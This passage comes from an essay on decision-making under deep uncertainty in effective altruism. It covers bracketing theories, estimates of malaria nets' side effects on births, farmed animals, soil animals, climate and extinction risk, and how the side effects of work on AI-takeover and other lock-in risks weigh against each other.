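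This view differs from the claim that the flow-through effects cancel out. Suppose the direct benefit is +6, and the donor then finds a new reason to think that nets harm the future, worth −8 on its own. Someone who believed that the other effects cancelled exactly should now stop giving, because 6 − 8 = −2. On Clifton's view, the donor still can't weigh the flow-through effects together, even with the new reason included, so those effects may still count for zero. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on the symmetry that DiGiovanni attacks, but a donor who follows it may keep giving after discovering a real sign of harm.

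Clifton is not fully convinced by the proposal and admits that the boundary between reasons we can weigh and reasons we can't isn't always clear. The defence is that best guesses and ranges of probabilities also involve arbitrary choices.

### Dividing up the world's value

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, replaces the two loose groups of reasons with a formal theory. The theory divides the world's total value among units and tests, for each unit, whether one option is better on every distribution in the donor's representor.

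The units could be people, each with a whole life, or person-moments, which are short stretches of a life. They could also be regions of space and time, such as one village during one week of 2300, together with whatever anyone experiences there.

The paper illustrates the theory with three units: a child whom AMF could save, a sick child who wants a wish, and the future. The future is worth −100 if the world runs out of resources and +50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% with Make-A-Wish and anywhere from 20% to 80% with AMF.

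| | Saved child | Sick child | Future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMF | 10 | 0 | −70 to +20 | −60 to +30 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | +5 | +6 |

The totals give no verdict under maximality. But only the comparison for the future is unclear, so the theory sets the future aside and AMF wins by 10 to 1. (Kollin and colleagues use 30% as the lowest chance with AMF. With that number AMF could never be better for the future than Make-A-Wish, so the future would count against AMF and their theory would give no verdict. A lower figure such as 20% repairs the example.)

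### Top-down and bottom-up

The theory has two versions, which give the same verdict on this donation but differ on some other choices. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each unit separately, drops the units for which the comparison is unclear, and adds up the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of units whose combined value gives a clear comparison. A group counts as largest if adding any more units would make its comparison unclear. There can be several such groups, and the top-down version ranks one option above the other only if it is better for at least one group and worse for none.

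Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara live by a river, and that the chance of a flood could be anything from 0 to 100%.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, flood | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, no flood | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, flood | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, no flood | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option A is clearly better for Ann. It is better for Ben only if the chance of a flood is above two-thirds, and better for Cara only if it is below one-third. Under the bottom-up version, we therefore leave out Ben and Cara and choose A for Ann's sake. Under the top-down version, all three people together form the largest group with a clear comparison, and B is better by 20 to 11.

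Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because B produces more value whether or not the river floods. More generally, the top-down version gives the same answer as the total whenever the total gives a clear one.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the other version. This pseudonymous essay, which won a prize in the competition for replies to DiGiovanni, argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so we should work out what is better for each person before adding anything up. Ann could object if we chose B, but neither Ben nor Cara could object to either option, because neither has a clear stake in the choice.

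The essay uses an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to show what pooling can hide. In an infinite line of people, there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, and each person's welfare rises by 100 units. The list of levels does not change, so a method that compares only the lists would show no improvement, even though everyone is much better off.

Kagan's example is a good reason to keep track of who gets what, but it doesn't show that we should ignore Ben and Cara. Everyone in Kagan's line gains, whereas choosing A is certain to leave either Ben or Cara 20 units worse off. One of the competition's judges made a similar point by inventing the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 under B. Twiggy does better under B, so even the rule of asking each person first gives different answers depending on how we pick people out.

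Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose that X, Y and Z affect only Ann and Ben, and that the chance of a flood is again completely open:

| | Ann | Ben, flood | Ben, no flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Bracketing ranks X above Y and Y above Z, because in both comparisons only the effect on Ann is clear. But it ranks Z above X, because Ben is clearly better off with Z than with X and gains more than Ann loses.

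A circle like this could lead someone to give up value with no gain in return. Suppose they hold X and can swap it for a slightly worse copy. If they refuse, they will be offered Y, and if they refuse that, Z. They prefer Z to X, so they would accept the last offer. Refusing Y would therefore leave them with Z, and they prefer Y to Z, so they would accept Y. The first offer is then in effect a choice between the worse copy and Y, and they take the worse copy, although they could have kept X by refusing all three offers.

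Kollin and colleagues reply that people should choose between whole plans, after excluding any plan that leads to a lower total than another workable plan on every distribution. This excludes the worse copy of X, because Z leads to a higher total on every distribution. Bracketing then selects the remaining plan that leads to Y. The rule prevents the bad trade, but Kollin and colleagues aren't confident in it, because it may not require people to gather information that would change what they can weigh.

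### Whether the division is arbitrary

DiGiovanni had objected to Clifton's sketch because people can divide effects in many ways. A donor may say that AMF saves children, call its other effects impossible to weigh, and conclude in favour of giving. But the donor could just as well say that the donation makes a possible future full of happy people less likely by raising the risk of extinction, call everything else impossible to weigh, and conclude against giving.

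Impartial Partially answers that people are a natural unit, which we can choose before knowing the verdict. We then count every effect on each person, near or distant, good or bad. This rules out picking a convenient effect, but it creates a problem with people who don't exist yet.

Suppose that Priya will be born in 2300 only if a donor gives to AMF, and Quentin only if the donor doesn't. If not existing counts as zero, and each of their lives would have an expected value between 20 and 90 units, giving is better for Priya and worse for Quentin. Suppose also that giving saves a child from malaria, who gains 10 units. We can tell whether giving is better or worse for each of the three, so the bottom-up version drops nobody, and the total effect of giving is anywhere from −60 to +80. In the top-down version, the child and Priya form one largest group, whose combined effects favour giving,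 and the child and Quentin form another, whose combined effects count against it. Neither version settles whether the donor should give. Any real donation changes the identities of a huge number of later people, so bracketing fails to remove the long-run effects it was supposed to remove.

Person-moments have the same problem. DiGiovanni holds that each moment of experience exists in only one possible world, so which far-future moments exist depends on whether the donor gives.

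Using regions of space and time as the units avoids this problem. If Priya and Quentin would live in the same place at the same time, the region is worth between 20 and 90 either way, so the difference lies between −70 and +70. Both versions of the view therefore set the region aside, and the verdict depends on the saved child. But the units most likely to produce a verdict are also the hardest to justify, since, as Clifton concedes, places and times don't seem to matter morally, whereas people do.

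Defenders of using people as the units have tried to solve this in other ways. Mogensen finds it incredible that someone who never exists has any level of welfare, even zero. If so, a donor could perhaps set Priya and Quentin aside. Impartial Partially argues that this goes too far, because the prospect of terrible suffering is surely a reason not to create a life. On its view, if saving Mel from malaria also led to the birth of Alice, who would suffer terribly, neither option would be better. It argues that the theory should be silent when the balance of people's interests really is unclear. DiGiovanni replied that such silence counts against the essay's claim that the theory preserves guidance for altruists, though not against the theory itself.

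Michael St Jules, who commented on the essay, suggested matching people across possible futures by the common causes of their psychology, such as genes from shared ancestors. Priya and Quentin might then count as counterparts, and a donor could compare them as if they were one person. Impartial Partially calls made-up counterparts a nonstarter for a theory about individual people.

Impartial Partially has since said that the theory could use person-moments instead of whole people. One judge thought person-moments were the more plausible unit, and the essay made that judge more favourable to the bottom-up version. The same judge doubted that any well-motivated version would guide action in practice, since a donation to AMF seems good for some far-future people and bad for others.

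### The sniper and the crystal ball

A participant in an EA Forum discussion tested DiGiovanni's objection on a simpler case. A sniper called Emily is aiming at a terrorist four miles away who is holding a child in front of him. At that distance, she will almost certainly miss them both. Hitting the terrorist would be worth a trillion units, and hitting the child would be worth minus a trillion. Firing also hurts Emily's shoulder, which is worth minus one unit.

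If the bullet were exactly as likely to hit the terrorist as the child, firing would have an expected value of −1, and Emily's commander should tell her to stand down. But the example assumes that the commander can't justify even treating the two outcomes as equally likely, because the wind and the Earth's rotation affect the shot in ways nobody can estimate. The total expected value then doesn't settle whether she should fire. If the commander sets aside where the bullet goes, only the harm to her shoulder is left, and she should stand down.

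The participant at first found this obvious and thought DiGiovanni's objection almost crazy here, but lost the intuition after more thought. The commander could instead set aside only the child, which favours firing, or only the terrorist, which favours standing down. Setting aside both feels more natural, but it is hard to say why it is better justified. Another participant suspected that we want Emily to stand down mainly because we hate to risk killing a child, a reason unrelated to her shoulder.

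When the units are people, the shoulder doesn't settle the choice under the formal theory either. Firing is worse for the child, who might be hit, and better for the terrorist's future victims, who might be spared. Both comparisons are clear, so the theory excludes no one and the total is still undetermined.

Comparing effects by region can imply that Emily should stand down. The pain in her shoulder would be in one known place, while the later consequences of the shot would be spread over many places, and the commander can't name one that would clearly gain. But suppose a crystal ball happens to show the commander a prison cell in Argentina that will be empty if Emily fires and full of starving people if she doesn't. Firing is clearly better for that cell, and much more is at stake there than in her shoulder, so the theory now implies that she should fire. The commander knows that firing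 would also change countless places the crystal ball doesn't show, for better or worse. It seems wrong to let one accidental glimpse decide, and a donor may worry that the visible benefits of nets are a similar glimpse.

Another objection is that bracketing can ignore a probable injury. In a comment on the prize essay, Toby Crisford imagined an act that gets him a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and has large long-run effects of unknown sign. If those effects make it unclear whether the injured person is worse off overall, bracketing leaves that person out and recommends the act. Impartial Partially replied that the injured person has no complaint based on welfare if they are no worse off in expectation, and that we have other moral reasons not to injure people. Another commenter pointed out that Crisford presumably doesn't know whether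 the snack improves his own life overall, in which case bracketing leaves him out too and recommends nothing.

### How much force a verdict has

Even if the division were satisfactory, DiGiovanni doubts that bracketing gives an altruist a very strong reason to act. He still cares about the effects it leaves out, and he thinks they provide reasons both for and against acting.

Impartial Partially answers that this would also undermine ordinary choices under risk. If saving a life also has even odds of leading to an enormous benefit or an enormous harm, we don't think the life matters less. But the comparison is limited, because saving the life in that case has the higher expected value, and a donor who needs bracketing can't say that about the nets.

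DiGiovanni prefers to bracket moral theories instead of effects. If someone is unsure which theory is right and impartial consequentialism favors no option, they can set it aside and follow the other theories they find plausible, such as commonsense morality. He thinks the boundary between impartial concern for consequences and other moral reasons is less arbitrary than a boundary between effects. He argues in part that a theory with no preference has no "complaint" against either option. *Impartial Partially* notes that the same argument supports dropping Ben and Cara, although DiGiovanni's own rule for moral theories is top-down.

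### Why bracketing tends to favour nets over lock-in

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term work. We can usually tell whether an option is better for the people it helps soon, but usually not whether it is better for people in the distant future, so bracketing sets effects on the distant future aside. This assumes we use units such as regions, which prevent Priya and Quentin from making those effects count again.

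Interventions on lock-in lose most of their value if we count only the effects we can weigh. Greaves and MacAskill argue that no reasonable representor (the set of probability distributions that represents someone's beliefs) includes a distribution on which AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues think this is far too confident. They argue that we may know a lock-in event would be good or bad without knowing whether our actions make it more likely. Following Friederich, they cite cuts to nuclear arsenals, which could weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens, which could help someone build a bioweapon.

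A lock-in intervention could still pass if its benefits to people alive today were clear. An AI takeover within a few decades might kill many of the children who sleep under AMF's nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 figures, $100 of AI work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a trillion. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected benefit to them is:

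8 billion ÷ 1 trillion = 0.008 lives

Nets save about 0.025 lives for the same money, about three times as many as the AI work. But the AI figure assumes a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century. If the chance were 1% and the work prevented the same share of catastrophes, it would save 0.08 lives, more than the nets. DiGiovanni doubts that we know of any project that lowers the risk in expectation. Even if one did, he expects the best animal welfare work would do more good once we set the far future aside.

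An intervention could also pass because its effect on the far future is clearly good. A search for dangerous asteroids may be the best candidate. Suppose it is worth +100 to the future on every distribution, while nets are worth +10 to a child and anything from −500 to +500 to the future. The search beats doing nothing. But we can't tell whether the search or the nets would be better for the future, because the nets' effects on it are so uncertain. Bracketing then drops the future and prefers the nets for the 10 units. The search would have to be worth more than 510 units to beat the nets on every distribution. A project aimed at lock-in might well have effects that much larger than the side effects of nets, but its supporters would have to show that those effects are good and put a limit on what the nets might do.

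A donor who brackets the far future still has to consider more than the children whom the nets save. If survivors eat chicken, for example, the donor also has reason to count the chickens that farmers raise for them over the next few decades, and the harm to those chickens may be clear enough to include in the total.

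## How large the side effects of malaria nets might be

Those chickens are one of several side effects of nets that people have tried to estimate. Most of the estimates start by assuming that a child who would have died grows up, so there is one more person to eat, work and burn fuel. Even this is uncertain, because parents whose children survive may have fewer children.

### Births

Parents who lose a child may have another to replace it, and parents who expect to lose one may have extra children in advance. A mother whose baby dies also stops breastfeeding, which makes her fertile again sooner. For these reasons, fewer children are born when more survive. But malaria also causes miscarriages and stillbirths, so preventing it directly increases births.

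In *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (2014), a review that GiveWell commissioned, David Roodman concluded that births rarely fall by more than the number of lives saved. Where women have about two children and plan their families, saving one child averts nearly one birth, so the population hardly changes. In places like Niger and Mali, where couples did little to limit family size, saving a child averts perhaps a third to a half of a birth.

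The evidence behind these figures is uneven. Across countries in 1990, one fewer child death per woman went with about four fewer births, but Roodman distrusts this comparison because women who have fewer children also have fewer who can die. He prefers studies that track which change came first. In 20 mostly rich countries during the twentieth century, death rates fell first, and roughly a generation later birth rates fell about 80% as much. In Uttar Pradesh, a poor Indian state, families had 0.37 to 0.52 extra births for each baby who died in its first month. An unfinished study of 43,000 women in northern Ghana found that losing a child made no difference to whether a woman had another.

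Women in the DRC have about six children on average, so families there are probably more like those in Niger than those in rich countries. If so, the nets in Ituri, which GiveWell expects to avert 2,500 deaths, would increase the population by about 1,250 to 1,700 people.

Newer evidence about nets themselves complicates this. Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility*, used surveys of more than 800,000 women in 35 African countries. They compared regions that differed in how much malaria they had before the campaigns and how many nets they received. They found that nets cut the risk of dying before age five by 11.5%. But nets also raised the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life, by 0.71. Women reported wanting fewer children and used more contraception,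 but they were also healthier and more sexually active. The rise lasted only one to three years, and fertility then fell, so women may have had the same children sooner.

It matters a great deal whether those births were extra or just early. Spread over 35 childbearing years, 0.71 children is about 20 more births a year for every 1,000 women, who would otherwise have had about 150. If one in ten of those 150 children would have died before age five, an 11.5% reduction in those deaths would prevent about two a year. While the effect lasted, nets would have added roughly ten births for each death they averted.

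Roodman describes a similar pattern in Sri Lanka, where births rose after a campaign in the late 1940s eradicated malaria. Most of the increase was in first births, and malaria is especially likely to end a first pregnancy. The African result is harder to interpret because births rose mostly among women who had finished primary school, while infant deaths fell only among the children of women who hadn't, so it isn't obvious that better health explains both.

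In a country like the DRC, each child saved adds, at a best guess, half to two-thirds of a person to the population. Total utilitarians, who count the happiness of everyone who ever lives, have to subtract the births averted when a child survives. *What is the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top life-saving charities*, an EA Forum discussion, puts the resulting loss of benefit at about 50%. If each child saved meant one fewer birth, the nets would add almost no years of life, though they would still spare parents the loss of a child. People who don't think that creating a happy person is a benefit would subtract nothing.

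Births rarely fall by more than the number of lives saved, so averted births can cancel most of the target effect but are unlikely to outweigh it, and so don't dominate the total in any of the three senses. Extra births could dominate the total's expected value, in the nets' favour, but only for someone who values new lives and believes the births Wilde and colleagues found were additional. Population size matters more for what follows, because most of the other side effects grow or shrink with it.

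### Farmed animals

*The Meat Eater Problem* (Plant, 2022) starts from the common moral views that we must save a stranger's life if we can easily do so, and that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering in factory farms. Someone who holds both views has a problem if the stranger will eat meat.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about animal welfare on the EA Forum, has tried to measure the problem. He first estimated how much the suffering of poultry reduces the benefit of saving a life in each of 14 African countries where GiveWell's top charities work:

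reduction = 1.42 × 0.332 × (poultry production per person ÷ world average)^1.5

The 1.42 means that a chicken raised for meat, on a farm with better conditions than usual, has a life 1.42 times as bad as the average human life is good, relative to what each can feel. The 0.332, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is a chicken's welfare range (the gap between the best and worst it can feel) as a fraction of a human's. Grilo used a power of 1.5 because he expects conditions to get worse as farms produce more.

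Grilo estimated that harm to chickens offsets an average of 2.67% of a donation's benefit to people, ranging from 0.03% in the DRC to 8% in South Sudan. By his estimate, chickens account for about 31% of the suffering of farmed animals worldwide, so he divided the average by 0.306 to include other farmed animals and got 8.72%. He used domestic chicken production because he lacked figures for consumption, so imported chicken isn't included.

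The formula, as he describes it, leaves out the number of birds per person. This is equivalent to using a world average of one, but he later estimates the average at 3.5. Using that figure would raise the 8.72% to about 31%.

The later estimates are much higher. Grilo (2024), in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, counted the animals alive for each person in 2022 and multiplied them by the harm to each animal. These are his figures for Nigeria, with harm measured in years of healthy human life:

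| | Animals per person | Harm per animal per year | Harm per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 1.12 | 0.754 | 0.84 |
| Farmed fish and other aquatic animals, except shrimp | 1.08 | 0.165 | 0.18 |
| Farmed shrimp | 4.08 | 0.265 | 1.08 |
| Total | | | 2.10 |

A year of life is worth about 0.91 healthy years to the average Nigerian, so the harm to animals is 2.3 times the benefit to the person. The ratio is 5.2 for India, 15.5 for the world and 34.6 for China. For Nigerian poultry alone, the harm rose from under 1% of the human benefit in the first calculation to 93% in the second. It rose because Grilo counted the birds directly in the second calculation and assumed that they lived in the conditions of ordinary industrial farms, not because Nigerian farms had changed that much.

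Half of the Nigerian total comes from shrimp, whose capacity for suffering is especially uncertain. With Rethink Priorities' low and high figures for shrimp and everything else unchanged, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 45. The calculation also describes the average Nigerian, while families who receive free nets are often poorer and may eat less meat. Grilo accepts this but notes that poorer people also report lower life satisfaction, so he isn't sure whether accounting for poverty would raise or lower the ratio. He is not confident that saving lives in Nigeria is harmful overall.

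A GiveWell employee, giving a personal view, replied that he places a much lower weight on animals. He would reject any weight that implied saving children's lives was bad on balance, though he couldn't give a tight philosophical defence of this. He also raised factual objections, such as that industrial farming may not reach remote villages, but said they weren't his real reasons. This suggests that better data on Nigerian diets wouldn't settle the disagreement.

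Averted births reduce this side effect. If saving one child averts half a birth, the population grows by only half a person, and the Nigerian ratio falls from 2.3 to about 1.2 for a donor who gives no weight to the averted birth itself. Where parents replace every child they lose, saving a child adds no meat-eaters, though healthier people may still earn more and buy more meat.

The direction of this effect is fairly clear for anyone who thinks that farmed animals have bad lives, but its size is uncertain. It is under 1% of the human benefit on the first estimate for the DRC, and more than twice the human benefit on the second estimate for Nigeria. A donor who accepts the Nigerian figure has to conclude that the expected harm to farmed animals outweighs the expected benefit to humans. If the donor can't choose between the estimates, they don't know whether the total effect is positive or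 negative.

But the harm may be cheap to offset. Grilo estimates that each dollar spent on campaigns to get hens out of cages prevents suffering equivalent to the loss of 4.59 years of healthy human life. At that rate, offsetting the harm from sixty years of an average Nigerian's diet would cost about $27, less than 1% of the cost of saving a life. The offset relies on the same sort of welfare estimates as the harm, so anyone concerned about the harm has reason to take the offset seriously.

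### Soil animals

Grilo (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, considered a longer chain of effects. More people need more food, which takes more farmland, and he estimated that farmland contains fewer soil animals than the savanna it replaces. Most of these animals are nematodes, which are tiny worms. The rest are mainly mites and springtails, which are small wingless relatives of insects.

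By his figures, GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $4,130, and people in low-income countries live for 64.9 years. These countries have about 8,700 square metres of farmland per person. Each dollar therefore keeps about 137 extra square metres under cultivation for a year:

64.9 ÷ 4,130 × 8,700 ≈ 137

A square metre of tropical savanna has about 2.99 million soil animals and a square metre of cropland about 1.26 million. Each dollar reduces the time that soil animals spend alive by about 237 million years in total:

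(2.99 million − 1.26 million) × 137 ≈ 237 million

For each human life saved, that is about a trillion years of animal life.

Grilo then estimated how good or bad those lives are. Rethink Priorities has no welfare range for nematodes, so he extrapolated from its figure for silkworms using the number of neurons. A young nematode has about 240 neurons, and he put its welfare range at 0.0000067 of a human's. He asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a best guess of how well wild nematodes fare and got −67% of the welfare of a fully healthy nematode. Multiplying the two numbers makes a year of a nematode's life worth about −0.0000045 healthy human years.

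With the mites and springtails included, each square metre of new cropland prevents suffering worth 8.15 healthy human years per year. That is about 1,110 for each dollar donated, compared with 0.0123 for the people whom the charities help:

1,110 ÷ 0.0123 ≈ 90,000

On these numbers, the net benefit of malaria nets is enormous, almost entirely because they reduce the number of worms. Grilo had also estimated that AMF's nets in the DRC harm mosquitoes 763 times as much as they benefit people, but this is small compared with the factor of 90,000.

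The result is very fragile. Grilo put the probability that nematodes have bad lives at only 59%. If their average welfare were +5% instead of −67%, with everything else unchanged, the total would be negative. He also had no figures for nematode density in each type of landscape, so he assumed 51.5 nematodes for every mite or springtail everywhere. Nematodes provide 93% of the benefit, so most of the result depends on a fall in their numbers that he inferred from other animals. The calculation also doesn't subtract averted births. If each child saved averted half a birth on average, the ratio would fall to about 45,000.

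The choice of welfare range matters even more. In a recalculation two months or so later, Grilo (2025), in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way*, added ants and termites and used a simpler formula:

welfare range = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)^exponent

The table shows how much the exponent changes the answer. The first and last rows come from a comment he made later. The nematode column assumes 240 neurons per nematode, compared with 86 billion for a human.

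| Exponent | Nematode's welfare range (human = 1) | Effect on soil animals ÷ benefit to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.9 billion |
| 0.19 | 0.02 | 263 million |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 610,000 |
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 0.000000000000000008 | 0.00001 |

An exponent of 0.19 best fits Rethink Priorities' published estimates for larger animals. Grilo preferred 0.5 in August 2025 and has since moved to 1, which cut his best guess from 610,000 to 41.5. No experiment prompted the change, and it is hard to think of one that could determine the right exponent.

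### The argument about nematodes

*Debate* (Grilo, 2025) argued that organisations which use Rethink Priorities' ranges should consider soil animals or explain why they don't. Two people who worked on the ranges objected. Bob Fischer, who led the project, said that his team designed the method to compare animals that already had good evidence of sentience, and that others shouldn't apply it to nematodes. Laura Duffy added that the method doesn't suit organisms without a complex brain. An early draft had given nematodes a 6.8% chance of being sentient, but she said that this depended largely on her own off-the-cuff reading of "probably not sentient" as 10% to 35%. The others whose views she used had put the chance below 1% or 2%.

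Grilo asked why the method should then apply to silkworms, which the draft gave an 8.2% chance. Duffy answered that Fischer had included young insects to see what the model implied, without really thinking it should extend to them. Grilo also cited evidence that nematodes can learn, remember and respond to morphine.

Fischer and Duffy are right that the 90,000 doesn't follow from their work, but a lower chance of sentience isn't enough to make the soil animals unimportant. Nick Laing, another critic, puts the chance for such creatures below one in 10,000. If we lower the nematodes' chance from 6.8% to one in 10,000 and reduce their share of the 90,000 in proportion, that share is still more than 120 times the human benefit. Laing, Fischer and Duffy also need a reason not to let small chances of enormous stakes decide what we do, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, and all three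 give one. Grilo replies that people wear seat belts on short trips, although the risk of dying in a crash is about three in a billion per kilometre.

The critics disagree about whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. Laing thinks that nematodes, if they feel anything, probably have good lives, because they mostly live without the constant stress that animals like deer face. On that view, replacing savanna with crops is a disaster. Michael St Jules thinks that the change could be bad even if the animals' lives are bad, because pesticides may kill them more painfully than nature does. Suppose a square metre of savanna has 3 million animals with a welfare of −1 each, and farming leaves 1.3 million with a welfare of −3 each. Total welfare falls from −3 million to −3.9 million, even though there are fewer animals.

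Grilo now largely agrees that the sign is unknown. He says the effect of a change in land use depends on how it changes the number of animals, how it changes the welfare of each one, and whether their lives were good to begin with. He asks these three questions separately about ants and termites, mites and springtails, and nematodes. To be sure that total welfare rises, we would need favourable answers to all nine questions, and he thinks we can't count on expanding farmland to give us any of them. Even the fall in nematode numbers is in doubt, since field studies are compatible with farmland having either more or fewer nematodes than forest or grassland. He recommends research on soil animals and no longer favours changing land use for their sake.

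The soil animals can dominate the total in any of the three senses, depending on how a donor handles this ignorance. If a donor treats good and bad nematode lives as exactly balanced possibilities, the worms dominate the outcome but cancel out of the expected value, which then depends on the saved child. If a donor adopts Gemini's guess of −67%, the worms make up almost all of the expected value, and the donor has a strong reason to give. If a donor thinks that no single number is justified, the sign of the total is undetermined. The third response seems the most reasonable for anyone who gives these animals any weight, because neither the exact balance nor the −67% is well supported.

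### Growth, climate and extinction

The evidence on economic growth is mixed. A study of Brazil that Roodman discusses found that people from malarial regions earned less than others if they grew up before a spraying campaign in the 1950s, but not if they were born after 1960. GiveWell already counts such a gain in its estimate for nets. But Wilde and colleagues warn that fewer deaths and more births temporarily leave each working adult with more children to support, which could slow growth. GiveWell has noted that faster population growth doesn't necessarily lower living standards. No estimate seems to combine these effects for nets, so we can't say whether growth adds to or reduces the benefit that GiveWell counts.

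The harm from climate change can at least be estimated roughly. Grilo multiplies average emissions of 6.6 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person per year by a harm to humans of 0.00957 healthy years per tonne. This gives 0.063 healthy years, or about 7% of what a year of life is worth to the average person. For someone who emitted a tenth as much, the harm would be less than 1% of what their life is worth to them. The effect is clearly negative but small, so it doesn't dominate the total in any sense unless warming also affects the very long run.

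We have arguments about how population growth affects existential risk, but no estimates. More people might speed up dangerous technologies, or they might include the researchers who make those technologies safe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a 1% larger world population, about 80 million people, would raise or lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Saving one child, which adds half a person to the population, would then change the risk by about 6 in 10 trillion. That amounts to 0.005 lives gained or lost if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, but about 60 if we count 10¹⁴ future lives, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. Extinction risk can therefore make it unclear whether the total effect is good or bad for a donor who counts future people, but it barely matters for one who doesn't.

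### Moral assumptions and missing facts

Some of these disagreements are about values and others are about the world:

| Side effect | Size compared with the benefit to people | Moral assumption that makes it matter | Main missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averted births | −33% to −50% where fertility is high | Creating happy lives is good | Whether births after net campaigns are extra or just early |
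| Farmed animals | Under −1% (DRC) to −230% (Nigeria) | Animals' suffering counts | What survivors will eat and how farms will treat animals |
| Soil animals | Anything from negligible to billions of times, good or bad | Tiny animals count even if they are unlikely to be sentient | Whether their lives are good, and how farmland changes them |
| Economic growth | No estimate | None beyond concern for people | The combined effect of better health and more dependants |
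| Climate | −7% at world-average emissions | None beyond concern for people | How much survivors will emit |
| Extinction risk | No estimate | Future lives count | Whether a larger population raises or lowers the risk |

Research could fill some of the gaps in the last column. Demographers could follow the women in Wilde and colleagues' surveys until they finish having children, and ecologists could count nematodes in savanna and in the fields next to it. A donor would still have to judge whether an averted birth is a loss and how much a nematode matters.

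A donor who cares only about people now alive can ignore averted births as such, farmed animals, soil animals and nearly all of the value at stake in extinction. The donor still has to consider crowding, jobs, climate damage, insecticide resistance and weaker pressure on governments to run clinics, because these affect living people. The available estimates of these effects are all far below the value of a child's life, though some effects have no estimate. Such a donor has good reason to think that nets do more good than harm.

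Few donors are quite so strict, since some of the children who will sleep under a net haven't been born yet. Counting those children changes little if donors still ignore animals and the distant future. The side effects we know about could plausibly outweigh the good of saving children only if donors also give weight to chickens, worms or people in the year 3000.

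## Side effects of one lock-in intervention on other lock-in events

A donor who cares about people in the year 3000 could try to help them directly by working against a bad lock-in event. The target effect would then be on the long-run future, so only a side effect of similar size could outweigh it. This is a clear advantage over paying for bed nets, because a child's life is so small compared with the long-run future that even a minute effect on a lock-in event could outweigh saving it.

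Suppose again that a good lock-in is worth a million units more than a bad one. A side effect that changes the chance of a good lock-in by 1 in 100,000 could then cancel the +10 target effect of a donation of nets. A project that lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 1 in 10,000 has a target effect of +100, so the same side effect would still leave a total of +90 or more. The effects on chickens, jobs and carbon emissions that complicate the case for nets barely matter for this project.

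But the side effects of lock-in work are probably larger too. Bed nets affect lock-in events only through slow changes in population and growth, whereas lock-in projects act on the companies, governments and technologies that will determine the outcomes of several such events. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how AI safety work could backfire, includes an October 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later joined Anthropic. Karnofsky thinks that most actions in AI affect policy, and that most policies either concentrate power or spread it out, so they have a high chance of doing harm. Some people want to give global health work a lower priority, but there is much less dispute about which direction is progress. In AI, he says, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite".

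People working on lock-in also can't use a defence that a bed net donor can. Many people feel that helping a stranger is right even if nobody can work out the total consequences. DiGiovanni, in *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, shares this feeling, but only where the help has no large side effects of unknown sign on others whom we can foresee about as well as the stranger. Research on killing farmed invertebrates humanely passes his test because its main risks are to digital minds in the distant future, which are harder to foresee. Efforts to prevent extinction fail it, partly because of what they might do to animals. A bed net donor can at least argue that the child they help is far easier to foresee than anyone a later lock-in might affect. But a permanent dictatorship is no more speculative than an AI takeover, so someone trying to prevent the takeover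 can't make the same argument about the dictatorship.

### Three possible futures

DiGiovanni has an example in which an intervention mostly works and may still do more harm than good. It moves 10 percentage points of probability from rule by rogue AIs to rule by benevolent humans, and 1 point from rogue AIs to malevolent humans. No real project could shift the odds this much, but the sign of the total depends only on the ratio of the two shifts. We know both shifts exactly, and we also know that the benevolent future is better than the rogue one, which is better than the malevolent one. The change in expected value is:

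0.10 × (benevolent − rogue) − 0.01 × (rogue − malevolent)

This is negative if the second gap is more than ten times the first. If each gap could be anything from 1 to 100 units, the total runs from −0.9 to +9.99:

0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.9

0.10 × 100 − 0.01 × 1 = +9.99

DiGiovanni's own ranges are narrower. He values the benevolent future at 70 to 75, the rogue one at 40 to 65 and the malevolent one at 0 to 30. The worst combination is a rogue future that is nearly as good as the benevolent one and a malevolent future worth nothing:

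0.10 × (70 − 65) − 0.01 × (65 − 0) = −0.15

The best combination gives +3.4. Under maximality, the donor therefore has no preference between this intervention and doing nothing.

If we drew the three values at random from these ranges, with every value in each range equally likely, the total would be negative less than once in 700 draws. DiGiovanni would object that this turns our ignorance into a precise probability that we haven't justified. The objection is fair, but if we accept it, the example depends heavily on maximality, under which one reasonable distribution is enough to remove a preference.

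We could rule out a negative total by learning that the benevolent future is worth at least 71.5, that the rogue one is worth at most 63.6, or that the malevolent one is worth at least 15. This would require learning about the futures themselves, such as whether rogue AIs would create happy minds or only machinery that feels nothing, and whether malevolent rulers would torture their subjects or merely neglect them. Better forecasts of what the intervention does wouldn't help, because the example already assumes we know this perfectly.

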